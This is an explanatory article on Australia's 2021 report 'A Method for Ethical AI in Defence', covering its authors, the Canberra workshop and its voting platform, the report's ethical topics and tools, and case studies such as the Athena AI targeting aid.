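# Kate Devitt and the authors of Australia's "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence" (2021)

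## The authors, their institutions and the status of the report

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (the Method) is a technical report on how people who build or buy military AI can find and manage its ethical risks. Kate Devitt, Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia wrote it after a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019, and Australia's Department of Defence released it in February 2021. The authors wrote it for Defence, the Australian term for the department and the Australian Defence Force (ADF) together, and for the companies that supply it.

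The Method consists mainly of questions for a project team. The five main questions are who is responsible for an AI system, how people control it, what reasons they have to trust it, how they can use it lawfully and how they record its actions. Twenty narrower topics come under these questions. The authors also supply three tools: a checklist, a table of ethical risks and, for larger programs, a template for a plan that the contractor writes and submits to Defence.

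Many organisations that wrote about AI ethics at the time published principles instead. In 2019 the US Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Australian government approved a set of civilian AI principles the same year. People at the Canberra workshop noted that such lists differ in kind and in justification, and that their items can contradict one another. They thought principles needed a clear methodology and further governance to have much effect. Devitt and colleagues therefore declined to propose a single set for Defence. A question has a practical advantage over a principle because a team has to write down an answer, which somebody else can then check. But two teams could give opposite answers to the question about control, and the question includes no standard for judging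 which of them had done enough.

The move away from principles left traces in the text. The table of the five areas still has "Ethical Principles and Topics" in its title, and several cross-references point to sections called "Governable" and "Trusted", although those sections are titled Governance and Trust. An earlier draft was probably closer to a list of principles.

The authors say that Defence may put its forces at a military disadvantage if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause unintended harm if it adopts AI too soon, without enough research and analysis. Their discussion of the Boeing 737 Max illustrates the second danger. The airliner's automated flight-control software caused hundreds of civilian deaths, and neither the operators nor the testing authorities knew enough about it.

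Delay can also do ethical harm, so the dilemma involves more than weighing military advantage against moral caution. Devitt and colleagues cite the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan as the kind of human error that image-recognition software might help to prevent. When the Australian Department of Defence (2021) announced the report, Chief Defence Scientist Tanya Monro said that ethical work had to go on in parallel with technical development. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then Head of Air Force Capability, wanted ethical and legal issues resolved at the same pace as the technology. That is a reasonable answer as long as the ethical work can keep up, but it gives a project manager little help when the engineering is ready and the ethical questions are still open.

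### What the law of war adds

Defence could not simply borrow a civilian list, because its people work under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and which most AI developers never have to deal with. Under its rule of distinction, armed forces must tell combatants from civilians and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Under its rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Human rights law still applies in wartime as the general law, with IHL as the special law for armed conflict.

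Civilian AI ethics lacks the duty of distinction, which requires soldiers to separate the people and objects they may attack from those they must spare. The Australian government's civilian principles include fairness, which means among other things that an AI system should not discriminate unfairly against individuals or groups. A bank can meet that standard by making sure its software treats similar applicants alike. Software that helps select targets has to discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets. A commander could not lawfully rely on it if it confused ambulances with troop carriers, even if it protected everyone's data, explained every output and showed no bias between ethnic groups. In an appendix comparing their five areas of inquiry, or facets, with other published frameworks, Devitt and colleagues enter "No equivalent" for law.

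A second legal duty applies before a weapon is fielded. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires any state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out these reviews itself. In its 2021 announcement, the department called Australia "proactive" in undertaking them.

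Reviewers conducting an Article 36 review need to know how a weapon will behave, which is harder to establish when it uses AI. In traditional testing, engineers define the desired response for every operating condition they anticipate. Devitt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on test methods for space exploration, point out that for AI the table of conditions and responses is too large to write out in full. They give the example of DeepMind's MuZero, an AI program that learned to play games without having the rules coded into it. Such a system may perform very well in settings its designers never described, but for the same reason a reviewer cannot check its possible responses one at a time.

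The reviews are also limited to weapons and ways of fighting, while much military AI has nothing to do with either. The workshop's planners wanted people to discuss software for recruitment, promotion, warehousing and record-keeping, among other uses. A promotion algorithm could damage a sergeant's career without undergoing a weapons review. The Method's questions apply to that algorithm as much as to a missile, which is one of the clearer reasons for having an ethical method in addition to the legal one.

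### The sponsors and the four authors

Three organisations planned and ran the workshop, including the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) and Plan Jericho. DSTG is the department's research arm, and its Aerospace Division produced the report. Plan Jericho is a Royal Australian Air Force innovation programme. Space and Defence's *Air Force innovation with Responsible AI* (2025) dates the programme's launch to 2015 and lists rapid capability development and "disruptive experimentation" among its current concerns.

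The third organisation, Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS), was Australia's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre. These centres bring government, industry and universities together in a shared research programme. Scholz (2021), in *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, described TAS as a not-for-profit company and a broker of industry and research for the ADF. The government announced it in July 2017, and it started in mid-2018 with money from the Commonwealth, Queensland and the ADF.

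Plan Jericho and TAS, the report's listed task sponsors, both existed to bring new technology into military service. That probably helps to explain why the report is mostly about how to develop military AI ethically, with rather little on whether Defence should do without some kinds of it. Critics of military technology were able to take part, however, and the International Committee of the Red Cross attended.

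Devitt and Gan were the lead planners. Gan, a wing commander working for Plan Jericho, organised the participation of Defence personnel. By November 2021 he was AI lead at Jericho Disruptive Innovation. In an article from that month (Australian Department of Defence, 2021), his example of an everyday system was a camera on the flight line that counts and classifies transport aircraft and sends the results to a dashboard, where staff can use them to plan arrivals and loading.

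Scholz was chief executive of TAS and a professor at RMIT University in Melbourne. The Method also includes his own research. In 2018 he and Jai Galliott, a defence ethicist who later took part in the workshop, proposed "minimally-just" AI for weapons. This software would block only plainly impermissible strikes, for example by detecting a red cross and diverting the weapon, and would not attempt full moral judgement. Scholz is no longer chief executive of TAS. Glen Schafer held the post when Defence Connect profiled the centre about six years after its founding. Bolia was DSTG's research leader for aerospace effectiveness. Like Scholz, he is on the workshop's list of speakers and facilitators.

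Devitt organised the academic and scientific side. She is a philosopher who works mainly in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and her doctoral thesis at Rutgers University was about how people should form and revise beliefs on uncertain evidence. Queensland University of Technology (QUT) dates the doctorate to 2013 in its staff profile *Kate Devitt*. As a research fellow at QUT in 2017 and 2018, she built a decision-making platform for the travel company Expedia. This work led to BetterBeliefs, the online platform used in the workshop. She declared a commercial interest in BetterBeliefs.

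Devitt joined DSTG as a researcher in social and ethical robotics in November 2018, eight months before the workshop opened, and stayed until 2021. From 2020 to 2023 she was also chief scientist of TAS and led its work on ethics, law and assurance (the evidence that a system is fit and safe to use). She was the report's first author, and when it came out she held posts at two of the three organisations behind it.

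Devitt now publishes and works as S. Kate Conroy, and the Australia and New Zealand School of Government gives both surnames in its profile, *Dr S. Kate Conroy*. According to the profile, she both advises the Queensland government on AI safety and assurance and leads on responsible AI for the Air Force. In Queensland she contributed to a method for assessing AI risks in government and to a framework for AI assurance that became the national standard in 2024. For the Air Force she has worked on the first AI system to run live inside one of its aircraft, the P-8A Poseidon patrol plane. According to ABC News (2026), she called that system "a helper, not a decider", because it presents data and feedback to the crew and leaves the decisions to them.

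In May 2026 the same outlet reported that she had become the first general manager of the Australian AI Safety Institute. But a spokesperson for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that the department had appointed her general manager for AI governance, with a team that was working to establish the institute. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, has since listed her as general manager of the AI Safety Institute in its speaker profile, *S. Kate Conroy*.

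The Australian AI Safety Institute tests new AI models, advises regulators on emerging harms and takes part in international work on AI safety. It is part of the industry department and has no regulatory powers. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported that Devitt would keep her role as an Air Force reservist.

### From workshop to release

Plan Jericho began developing the idea of an AI ethics workshop in 2018, and the three organisations agreed in early 2019 to run it together. It ran from 30 July to 1 August 2019, and 104 people from 45 organisations attended. The authors then consulted people across Defence and continued revising the report. Its copyright notice is from 2020, as is the *Nature* paper on MuZero in its reference list. The report is dated January 2021, and Defence released it on 16 February 2021.

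The report had little official standing. According to the disclaimer on its cover, it covers only what came out of the workshop and is not "an official position of Defence". The executive summary contains a similar statement about the Australian government. Defence approved the text only for public release. The authors wrote that their outputs "will support" the development of policy and doctrine, but Defence's announcement referred more cautiously to the "potential development" of such policy.

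The disclaimer attributes the report's contents to participants and stakeholders. That is fair enough for the topics, but the organisers produced the three tools, which they described as "currently under internal review". They presented the contractor's plan as one possible example and stated that nobody had approved its content for official use. The plan's list of applicable documents has a single entry, an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", preceded by a row of Xs that is presumably a placeholder for a future document's reference number.

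A project manager in 2021 was therefore free to ignore the Method, although IHL and the duty to review new weapons still bound Defence. Roberts hoped that projects would adopt the tools voluntarily, and named the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones, as a suitable candidate. The Australian Department of Defence did not issue official policy on the subject until its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026).

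## How the workshop produced five questions and twenty topics

The organisers of the Canberra workshop wanted ethical claims that came with evidence, so they combined talks and group discussion with BetterBeliefs, an online platform Devitt had helped build. Participants used it to post claims, link to evidence and vote. Afterwards the organisers filtered the claims by score, consulted people across Defence and sorted the results into twenty topics under five facets.

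The attendees included people from universities, government agencies, the armed services and the arms industry. Computerworld reported in August 2019 that BAE Systems, Thales and Boeing's Phantom Works had sent people, as had three smaller makers of military robots and drones. An attendee wrote in The Strategist's *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019) that the ethical issues were generally seen as "significant but manageable", and found this unsurprising given who had sponsored the event. Some attendees doubted the value of AI, but the workshop's aim of developing a method for AI projects presupposed that Defence would have some.

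### From eight tables to 84 claims

Participants worked at eight tables, each with its own military context. Four tables covered warfighting: force application (attacking), force protection, force sustainment (supplying and supporting troops in the field) and situational understanding. Three covered personnel, logistics and business processes behind the lines, and the last covered anything else. The organisers adapted these contexts from the ADF's six warfighting functions, partly to stop autonomous weapons from dominating the discussion. They left out one function, command, because it overlaps with all the others. They admitted this was "somewhat controversial", since there was significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other function. Command later became one of the twenty topics.

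Speakers briefed participants on the types of decision that people and AI might make together, then on the psychology of working with machines, and finally on civilian AI principles. After each briefing, the group at each table looked for an ethical problem in its own context, searched online for evidence and posted claims. In the third session, the groups also looked for evidence against the civilian principles.

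The organisers asked for simple propositions that a reasonable person could accept or reject, ideally with words such as "ought", "never" or "permitted". Their example was that dogs ought to be the only companion animals allowed in an aeroplane cabin. They did not define AI, and they encouraged people to post claims they doubted or disbelieved.

The platform stayed open until 31 August 2019, and people who could not travel to Canberra could use it remotely. Only 56 of the 104 attendees used it. They posted 84 claims and 227 items of evidence, rated one another's evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. The average claim had about 2.7 items of evidence and 11.5 votes. Devitt and colleagues called the data "patchy" and noted that it lacked contributions from the speakers.

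### How the platform scored a claim

BetterBeliefs gave every claim two scores. Degree of belief is the share of voters who agree with the claim, from 0 to 1. Weight of evidence combines the number of evidence items with their quality, which users rate in stars. Refuting items offset supporting ones, so a claim with good evidence on both sides has a weight close to 0. The weight has no upper limit because users can always add more evidence.

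To pass the filter, a claim needed:

- a weight of evidence above 7
- a degree of belief above 0.8
- more than 2 items of evidence
- more than 11 contributors.

The belief test was strict. Suppose 14 people vote on the claim that a supply system should record every order a human overrides. If 12 of them agree, the degree of belief is 12/14, or 0.86, and the claim passes the test. If 10 agree, the score is 0.71 and the claim fails, although more than two-thirds of the voters supported it. With 12 votes, the claim would still need at least three items of evidence and a weight above 7.

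Describing the score as the share of voters is a slight simplification. Devitt, Pearce and colleagues explain in *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making* (2021) that the software uses a statistical model (Bernoulli-Beta) in which confidence in the score grows with the number of votes. In their sample of data from 2018, a claim with two votes in favour and none against scored 0.8 rather than 1. All nine claims in the sample fit a rule that adds one imaginary vote on each side before taking the share in favour. If the workshop's scores followed the same rule, 12 votes out of 14 would give 13/16, or 0.81, and the claim would only just pass.

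Outsiders cannot check the weight of evidence in this way because the designers had not published the platform's statistical methods, so it is hard to say how demanding a cut-off of 7 was. In the 2018 sample, two claims scored above 7 with only two ratings of their evidence. If the scale was the same a year later, two generous ratings may have been enough to meet the cut-off.

The platform lets decision-makers move the cut-offs with sliders, and its designers advise setting them higher when a decision is risky or expensive. Devitt and colleagues do not explain why they chose their four values for the workshop.

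### What the filter left out

The platform's dashboard shows passing claims in a green zone. Red claims have strong support but too little evidence, and amber claims have plenty of evidence but too little support. White claims are contentious, with mixed or low belief, limited or conflicting evidence, or both. Devitt and colleagues built their topics on the green claims and left the rest for further study.

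This is a serious weakness in a method for finding ethical risks. A claim that an autonomous weapon may sometimes fire without human approval might divide the room evenly and attract strong evidence on both sides, and it would then fail on both belief and weight. A claim that AI systems should be safe would pass much more easily, and the Method's discussion of safety begins with participants indicating that they should be. In their paper on the platform, Devitt and colleagues wrote that controversy is evidence for decision-makers and a reason to take opposing arguments seriously. A list of the claims that most divided the participants would have been useful to Defence.

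The participants also provided the quality scores. Their sources ranged from Wikipedia articles and blog posts to peer-reviewed research. The designers had identified six qualities of good information, including accuracy and relevance, but thought rating each one would be too tiring, so users gave a single star rating based on whichever qualities they thought mattered. The designers don't mention giving experts' ratings extra weight, so an engineer's rating of a legal argument apparently counted as much as a lawyer's.

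A prize gave participants another reason to seek approval. Half of its 100 points depended on how highly other users rated a person's evidence and how many of them rated it. Another 30 points were for the amount of evidence a person posted, and 20 were for rating other people's contributions. The prize probably encouraged people to take part, but a participant who posted unwelcome counter-evidence risked losing points.

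The organisers preferred BetterBeliefs to an ordinary discussion because of earlier users' experience with it. Users who were quiet in meetings had valued a safe place to develop their ideas. People low in an organisation's hierarchy had been more active on the platform than their superiors, and their ideas had gained more support. Both findings were relevant to a workshop attended by people of different military ranks.

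The platform's designers based their theoretical case on Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree that should change with the evidence. On this view, a conclusion is easier to defend when more people of different kinds have tested it independently. The designers also appealed to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be right in a larger group. For example, if each of eleven voters is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time.

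The workshop met these conditions only partly. People discussed the problems at their tables before they posted and voted, and the platform displayed the current support for each claim. The platform's designers knew that users might follow the crowd, or mark down evidence against their own claims, and wrote that software could detect both habits. Devitt and colleagues do not report checking the workshop data for either. They also treated a minimum number of contributors as a measure of diversity, although twelve people from one branch of Defence would meet it. It is also unclear what would show that a voter was "right" about an ethical claim.

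Before the workshop, its leaders posted example claims, and the organisers added others adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles from the engineering body IEEE. These claims had longer than the rest to collect votes and evidence. Several topics, including effectiveness, transparency, accountability, and misuse and risks, closely match IEEE principles. Their inclusion is therefore weak evidence that participants arrived at them independently, though they may well have deserved their places.

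The authors settled the topics by combining the claims that passed the vote with advice from DSTG, the ADF and TAS and with existing ethical frameworks. They print a chart of the 84 claims but don't list the ones that passed, so readers cannot tell which topics came mainly from the votes and which from the later consultation.

The planned product also seems to have changed. In 2019, a Defence spokesperson told Computerworld that the workshop had produced draft principles for Defence to evaluate and approve. The outlet expected them to appear in a chapter of military doctrine by the end of 2020. The 2021 report had no official standing and offered questions and topics.

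Devitt and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They described their findings as the results of one workshop, said that some excluded ideas might prove valid, and recommended further workshops. The twenty topics are therefore a reasonable starting list, but a project team should not assume that an issue is minor because it is missing from it.

### Devitt's interest in BetterBeliefs

Devitt had a personal stake in the platform. QUT owns the intellectual property, but by 28 June 2019 it had licensed the platform to BetterBeliefs Pty Ltd, where Devitt was chief executive. She was then helping to plan the workshop, which was about a month away.

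She disclosed all this in an appendix to the report. According to her declaration, she told her supervisor about the platform when she joined DSTG, and the group's director of commercialisation approved its use at the workshop after discussing it with her. Defence paid nothing for the trial. She told participants about her interest and said she was using the platform as a DSTG employee, "not for commercial gain". Tamara Pearce, the company's chief operating officer, managed the trial agreement with Plan Jericho and handled any commercial enquiries.

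These were sensible precautions against a financial conflict, but a free trial can still benefit a company. The *BetterBeliefs* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists the Defence work as one of three case studies. Defence Connect's *CONTESTED GROUND* described Devitt as the company's chief executive after she had left TAS.

Even with the declaration, Devitt had an interest in showing that the platform worked, because she helped to design it, choose it for the workshop and interpret the results. The report contains no sign that she influenced the scores improperly. An outside analyst, or a published file of claims, votes and ratings, would have made the findings easier to trust.

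### The topics and some of their hardest problems

The authors sorted the twenty topics into the five facets as follows.

| Facet and question | Topics |
|---|---|
| **Responsibility:** Who answers for an AI system? | Command; education |
| **Governance:** How do people control it? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| **Trust:** What reasons do they have to trust it? | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; test and evaluation |
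| **Law:** How can they use it lawfully? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| **Traceability:** How do they record its actions? | Accountability; explainability |

The topic "sovereign capability" is about Australia's dependence on foreign suppliers. "Authority pathway" covers AI that helps people make ethical decisions in combat, and "data subjects" are the Defence personnel whose records an AI system might use. An appendix adds a twenty-first topic, "Empowerment", under governance, but the authors do not discuss it.

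**Command.** Participants asked who is in command when an AI system contributes to a decision. It could be the programmer, the buyer, the person who deployed the system or the person who relied on it. One suggestion, drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was to allocate responsibility across everyone and everything that causally contributed to the decision. This could protect operators from becoming what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the wider system.

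If many people each hold a small share of the responsibility for a harm, perhaps none of them had both the knowledge and the authority to prevent it. Devitt and colleagues say commanders must understand a system's behaviour and its likely consequences well enough to use it ethically, which is why participants emphasized education so strongly. Training may not be enough for a system that keeps learning in the field, since it could soon behave differently from the version the commander studied.

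**Confidence.** Suppose an AI system identifies a vehicle as an enemy truck and reports 65 per cent confidence. The operator might assume the system is right in 65 of every 100 such cases, but that assumption is justified only if somebody has checked the system's reported confidence against its actual results in similar conditions.

The number may also measure something narrower than the operator assumes. Many image classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns their internal scores into values that add up to 1. If engineers have trained a classifier to recognise only trucks, tanks and buses, it will divide that 1 among those three categories even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. Devitt and colleagues therefore say that the system should also report its confidence that the object belongs to one of its categories at all, which requires a different method. Even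 then, the operator has to consider the consequences of a mistake. A 65 per cent chance of being right may be enough for planning where to park an aircraft but far too low for an attack.

The authors' model divides trust into competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). People can trust a person or system on one but not the other. A passenger may trust a human driver's intentions more than a self-driving car's but think the car drives better. People likewise rely on Google Maps for directions even if they distrust what Google does with their data.

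Devitt and colleagues attribute integrity to the people and organisations that build and operate machines, not to the machines themselves. This distinction is useful for a buyer because tests on a range can provide evidence of competence but reveal little about whether a supplier has been honest about its training data or left a way into the software. The model does not help much when a buyer has to choose between an excellent system from a doubtful supplier and a mediocre one from a reliable partner, because Devitt and colleagues suggest no way to weigh competence against integrity. They offer the model, which draws partly on Devitt's earlier work, as one framework among several.

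**Protected symbols.** Participants thought that AI could prevent some mistaken attacks by recognising a red cross, a red crescent or a sign of surrender. Such attacks can also result from human failures other than not seeing a symbol. Devitt and colleagues discuss attacks by military forces on hospitals that were already on no-strike lists.

An enemy can exploit the same protection. Fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan used ambulances as vehicle bombs, and an enemy who knew that a weapon always avoided a red cross would have a reason to paint one on an ammunition truck. Devitt and colleagues class such deception as perfidy, which is unlawful, but the law does not help the software tell a genuine emblem from a false one. A commander with better intelligence could override the system, but that would bring back the risk of human error that the software was meant to remove.

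Participants wanted organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision after a bad outcome and reconstruct how it was made. Australian law already requires government departments to keep records of certain decisions. For an AI system, the authors would add records of its data, training, tests, decision models and actions, and of the training of the people involved.

The USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, shows the value and limits of this. The ship's computer records showed a civilian transponder signal, but several crew members remembered an F-14 fighter, and some remembered a military signal. Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing. An investigator could use the records to correct those memories, but could not tell from the records alone why the commanding officer went ahead. Devitt and colleagues suggest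 that he believed a coordinated attack was under way, which was plausible because speedboats were attacking his ship. An investigator would therefore also need to know what people saw and believed. A good record might also show that a decision was reasonable at the time even though it turned out badly.

### How the facets compare with other principles

In an appendix, Devitt and colleagues matched their facets with several published frameworks, including the American defence principles and the Australian government's civilian ones.

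| Facet | US defence principles | Australian civilian principles |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Responsible | Human, social and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values |
| Governance | Governable | Transparency and explainability |
| Trust | Equitable; reliable | Reliability and safety; fairness; privacy protection and security; contestability |
| Law | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Traceability | Traceable | Accountability |

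The empty row for law is the clearest difference, but users of the other frameworks still have legal duties. American forces must follow IHL whether or not a list of AI principles includes a heading for it. "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence" makes law a separate facet, which prompts project teams to consider it during design.

Some of the matches are loose. The Australian civilian principle of transparency is meant to let people know when an AI system significantly affects them. The Method uses the same word for an operator's awareness of what a system is doing and is set to do. A military system could be transparent to its operator while the people it was tracking knew nothing about it. The civilian accountability principle requires that the people responsible for each phase of a system's life be identifiable, which would fit at least as well under responsibility as under traceability.

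Contestability, the ability to challenge an AI system's use or output, is also harder to transfer to the armed forces. Workshop participants thought Defence should work out how people could contest AI within military decision-making and tell the public where its approach differed from civilian practice.

The American list is stricter in one respect. Its "governable" principle calls for a way to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended escalatory behaviour. The Method lists seven topics under the question of how people control AI, but none of them specifically requires an off switch.

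## The three tools and their first two uses

The workshop's organisers designed the Method's three tools to help project teams write down their answers about the facets and topics and act on those answers. The tools are a checklist, a table of risks called the Ethical AI Risk Matrix, and a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), which contractors on some larger projects would also submit to Defence.

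Devitt and colleagues point out that developers already have to document technical risks. They argue that similar documents for ethical risks would lead developers to notice problems early and try to reduce them. They also want each risk assigned to a person, and people to answer for decisions about how to handle it. The case for starting early is fairly strong, because a company can add a necessary human check to its software during design, but by delivery it may have built the whole system to work without one.

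### The checklist and the risk matrix

The checklist has six steps. A project team should:

1. describe the military context in which people will use the AI
2. explain the types of decision it supports
3. explain how it works with human operators, and how the team will guard against misuse
4. explain which ethical frameworks the team will use
5. employ experts to guide development
6. test the system with suitable verification and validation techniques.

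The first four steps produce a written description of the system, and the last two commit the team to hiring people and running tests. For the second step, an appendix sorts decisions by whether one party or several make them and whether they happen once or in sequence. Firing a weapon at a hostile target is a single decision, while keeping a mission supplied for months takes a series of them. For the fifth step, the authors suggest experts in military ethics, law, decision science, human factors and data science.

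The checklist has no pass mark. A team could complete that part of the third step by writing that the operator has two seconds to stop an attack, even if two seconds was far too short.

The Ethical AI Risk Matrix is a table with eight columns and a row for each project activity. Devitt and colleagues completed one row as an example.

| Column | What the team enters | The completed example |
|---|---|---|
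| Activities | The activity | "AI project activity" |
| Ethical issue | The issue that the activity should address | Unjust biases in the algorithm |
| Risks | The risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses the issue | High |
| Actions | Specific steps to take | Evaluate the bias and reduce it |
| Timeline | When the work will happen | First and second quarters |
| Outcome | The intended result | Less risk to the project, for example through more support from stakeholders |
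| Assignee | The responsible person or people | "Stakeholder #1" |
| Status | Progress so far | 50% complete |

The Risks column covers risks to the project, which may differ from risks to the people the system affects. Recruitment software that unfairly marked down women might still fill every vacancy on time and within budget. The risk to the project's objectives would then be low, but the harm to the rejected applicants could be serious. A team could solve this by making fair treatment one of its objectives, but the instructions do not call for this. Even the example's intended outcome is a benefit to the project. The two-page summary that Devitt and colleagues issued with the report has the same wording about project objectives.

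The example's "50% complete" is also vague. It could mean that the team has halved the bias or that it has run half of its tests, and the row contains no measurement of bias to show which is meant.

The Assignee column does more for accountability, because a reviewer can see whom to ask about a risk. But the assigned person may not have the authority to deal with it. An engineer who found serious bias a month before delivery might be able to report it but not delay delivery. The matrix also has no column for the person who decided to accept the remaining risk. Individual accountability is also an aim of the Australian Department of Defence's 2026 policy, which covers decisions and outcomes involving AI.

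### The contractor's plan

The LEAPP is the most detailed tool. Devitt and colleagues drafted it as a data item description, a specification of what a contractor's document must contain. Much of it repeats the checklist, but the contractor would also have to:

- identify the design milestones at which it will run legal and ethical tests
- explain how it will manage and monitor its subcontractors' work
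- base training for operators and maintenance staff on the legal and ethical requirements
- describe its methods for answering the Method's five main questions.

Some contracts would also require a working group on legal and ethical assurance, and the contractor would set out the group's membership, aims and meetings. Defence would use the plan to follow the contractor's progress, assess risks and prepare for Article 36 weapons reviews.

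A contractor needs a LEAPP when its ethical risk assessment is "above a certain threshold", but "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence" does not set the threshold, provide a risk scale or specify who would make the assessment. It is therefore unclear whether the "High" in the report's own example would be enough. The executive summary describes the LEAPP as a tool for larger programs, so it is also unclear whether a small but dangerous project, such as a cheap drone that selects its own targets, would need one.

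The draft's requirements also include the still unnumbered "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", so a contractor could not have known everything its plan had to satisfy. Devitt and colleagues intended to send the draft to Defence and industry for comment before anyone considered it for contracts. Neither of the first two case studies reports using the draft.

### Athena AI and "minimally just" weapons

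The first case study covers Athena AI, software that helps soldiers recognise people and objects they are not allowed to attack. Stephen Bornstein, an engineer and army reservist, developed it with his company Cyborg Dynamics. The concept came from a paper by Scholz, according to *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets* (Bradley, 2021).

Scholz and Galliott proposed "minimally just" AI, or MinAI. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) describes a weapon that receives its target from people in the usual way but keeps checking the target area with its own sensors. If it detects an unexpected red cross or sign of surrender, it overrides the order and switches to a safe alternative, such as aborting the strike.

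Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally just" AI, or MaxAI, which would work out whether a proposed attack was ethically permissible. Their main example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software that checks lethal actions against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such a system has to reason about proportionality and conflicts between interests, which they think creates more opportunities for fatal errors. A MinAI system only has to recognise a short list of things it must not hit. They conclude that people have a moral duty to develop MinAI but not MaxAI, though MaxAI may sometimes do good.

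Galliott and Scholz answer the objection that enemies could misuse the red cross by saying that the weapon would respond only to protected symbols the strike's planners had not expected. If the planners already knew about a false emblem, they could approve the attack in advance. This deals with the known deception, but a planner who mistook a real hospital for a fake one could also approve that strike, and the weapon would carry it out.

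Another objection is that small changes to an object's appearance can fool image-recognition software. In one experiment, researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to a stop sign, and a classifier classified it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed sign. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team that tested the same signs on software that first finds an object in the scene and then classifies it. That software recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz accept that the question needs more research.

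A table in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible errors when a human operator and a MinAI weapon can each stop an attack. An attack on a protected site would go ahead only if both failed to recognise the site. Suppose the operator misses 10 in every 100 protected sites, the machine misses 20, and their errors are independent. Together they would miss 2 in 100. But either can also stop a lawful attack by mistake. If each wrongly treats 5 in 100 lawful targets as protected, together they would stop nearly 10 in 100 lawful attacks. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because smoke could hide a red cross from both.

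Athena AI provides less protection than this because it only alerts the operator, who can still go ahead. Its benefit depends on whether the operator pays attention to the alert.

### How the Athena team worked

Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe the development process in a paper that shares its main title with the Method. The project began in 2018. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions based on limited intelligence, and academics, Defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. The team used the scenarios to plan the user interface and the rules the software would have to apply.

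The team then held workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts, who discussed how AI might support IHL and the rules of engagement, and how that might be coded. The workshops led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework. Bornstein told Bradley that the framework was ready before his team had coded any algorithms. The team reviews it every six months, taking into account the neural networks' performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons-review experts.

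The team used the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute, for questions about data. It prompted the engineers to consider what would happen if their data was biased or the system mislabelled something. They entered the risks they found in an ethical risk matrix, with an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each. At every milestone, they checked whether they had reduced each risk or removed it through a design choice, or still needed to monitor it.

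This is a more convincing use of the matrix than the single row in the Method. The six-monthly reviews are also sensible, because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour. Roberson and colleagues point out that Article 36 reviews usually come late in acquisition, which leaves little chance to revise a design. The Athena team instead worked with a specialist weapons-review firm during development.

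The paper contains no rows from the team's matrix, however, so readers cannot see which risks the team found or how it dealt with them. The team had made "improved ethical decision making" a core indicator of technical performance, but Roberson and colleagues report no measurements of it. They wrote that testing was still to come, including an independent evaluation by human factors researchers at DSTG.

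Bornstein later said that DSTG had assessed Athena in an exercise with soldiers who direct air strikes, in which civilians and protected people changed roles. He told Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that the software led to faster and more lawful decisions, but he gave no figures. By then the American video-processing company SightLine Applications had bought Athena AI, and he had joined its executive team.

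The project is also a poor test of the Method because it helped produce the Method. Roberson and colleagues say some of the project's ethical methods became tools in the 2021 report. Cyborg Dynamics had also sent people to the Canberra workshop.

### One analyst and an imagined control system

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan made what their *Case Study* (2022) calls the first formal application of the Method. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, worked on it full-time from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021. She finished two days before Defence released the Method.

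Her subject was an imagined command-and-control system, modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built together. An operator chooses a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. In a 2018 exercise, one person managed 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each would normally need about four people, so the operator was doing the work of about 68. Defence Science and Technology Group's *Ethical AI within Defence* (2022) gives around 86, probably by mistake.

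The imagined version would also monitor the operator's voice and eye movements. If the operator seemed overloaded, it could show less information or take over more tasks.

Gaetjens used an adapted version of the checklist, but not the matrix or the LEAPP. She read documents, watched a demonstration and interviewed experts, including her two co-authors. She then examined the system under each of the twenty topics and developed seven scenarios to illustrate the most serious risks.

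In one scenario, a drone detects suspicious activity in a building, and a commander orders troops to clear it. A ground robot goes inside and finds toys and children's books but no people, so the system classifies the occupants as probably children. Friendly troops outside have seen adult-sized figures and heard reports of gunfire. They think the occupants are enemy fighters, but they are not certain.

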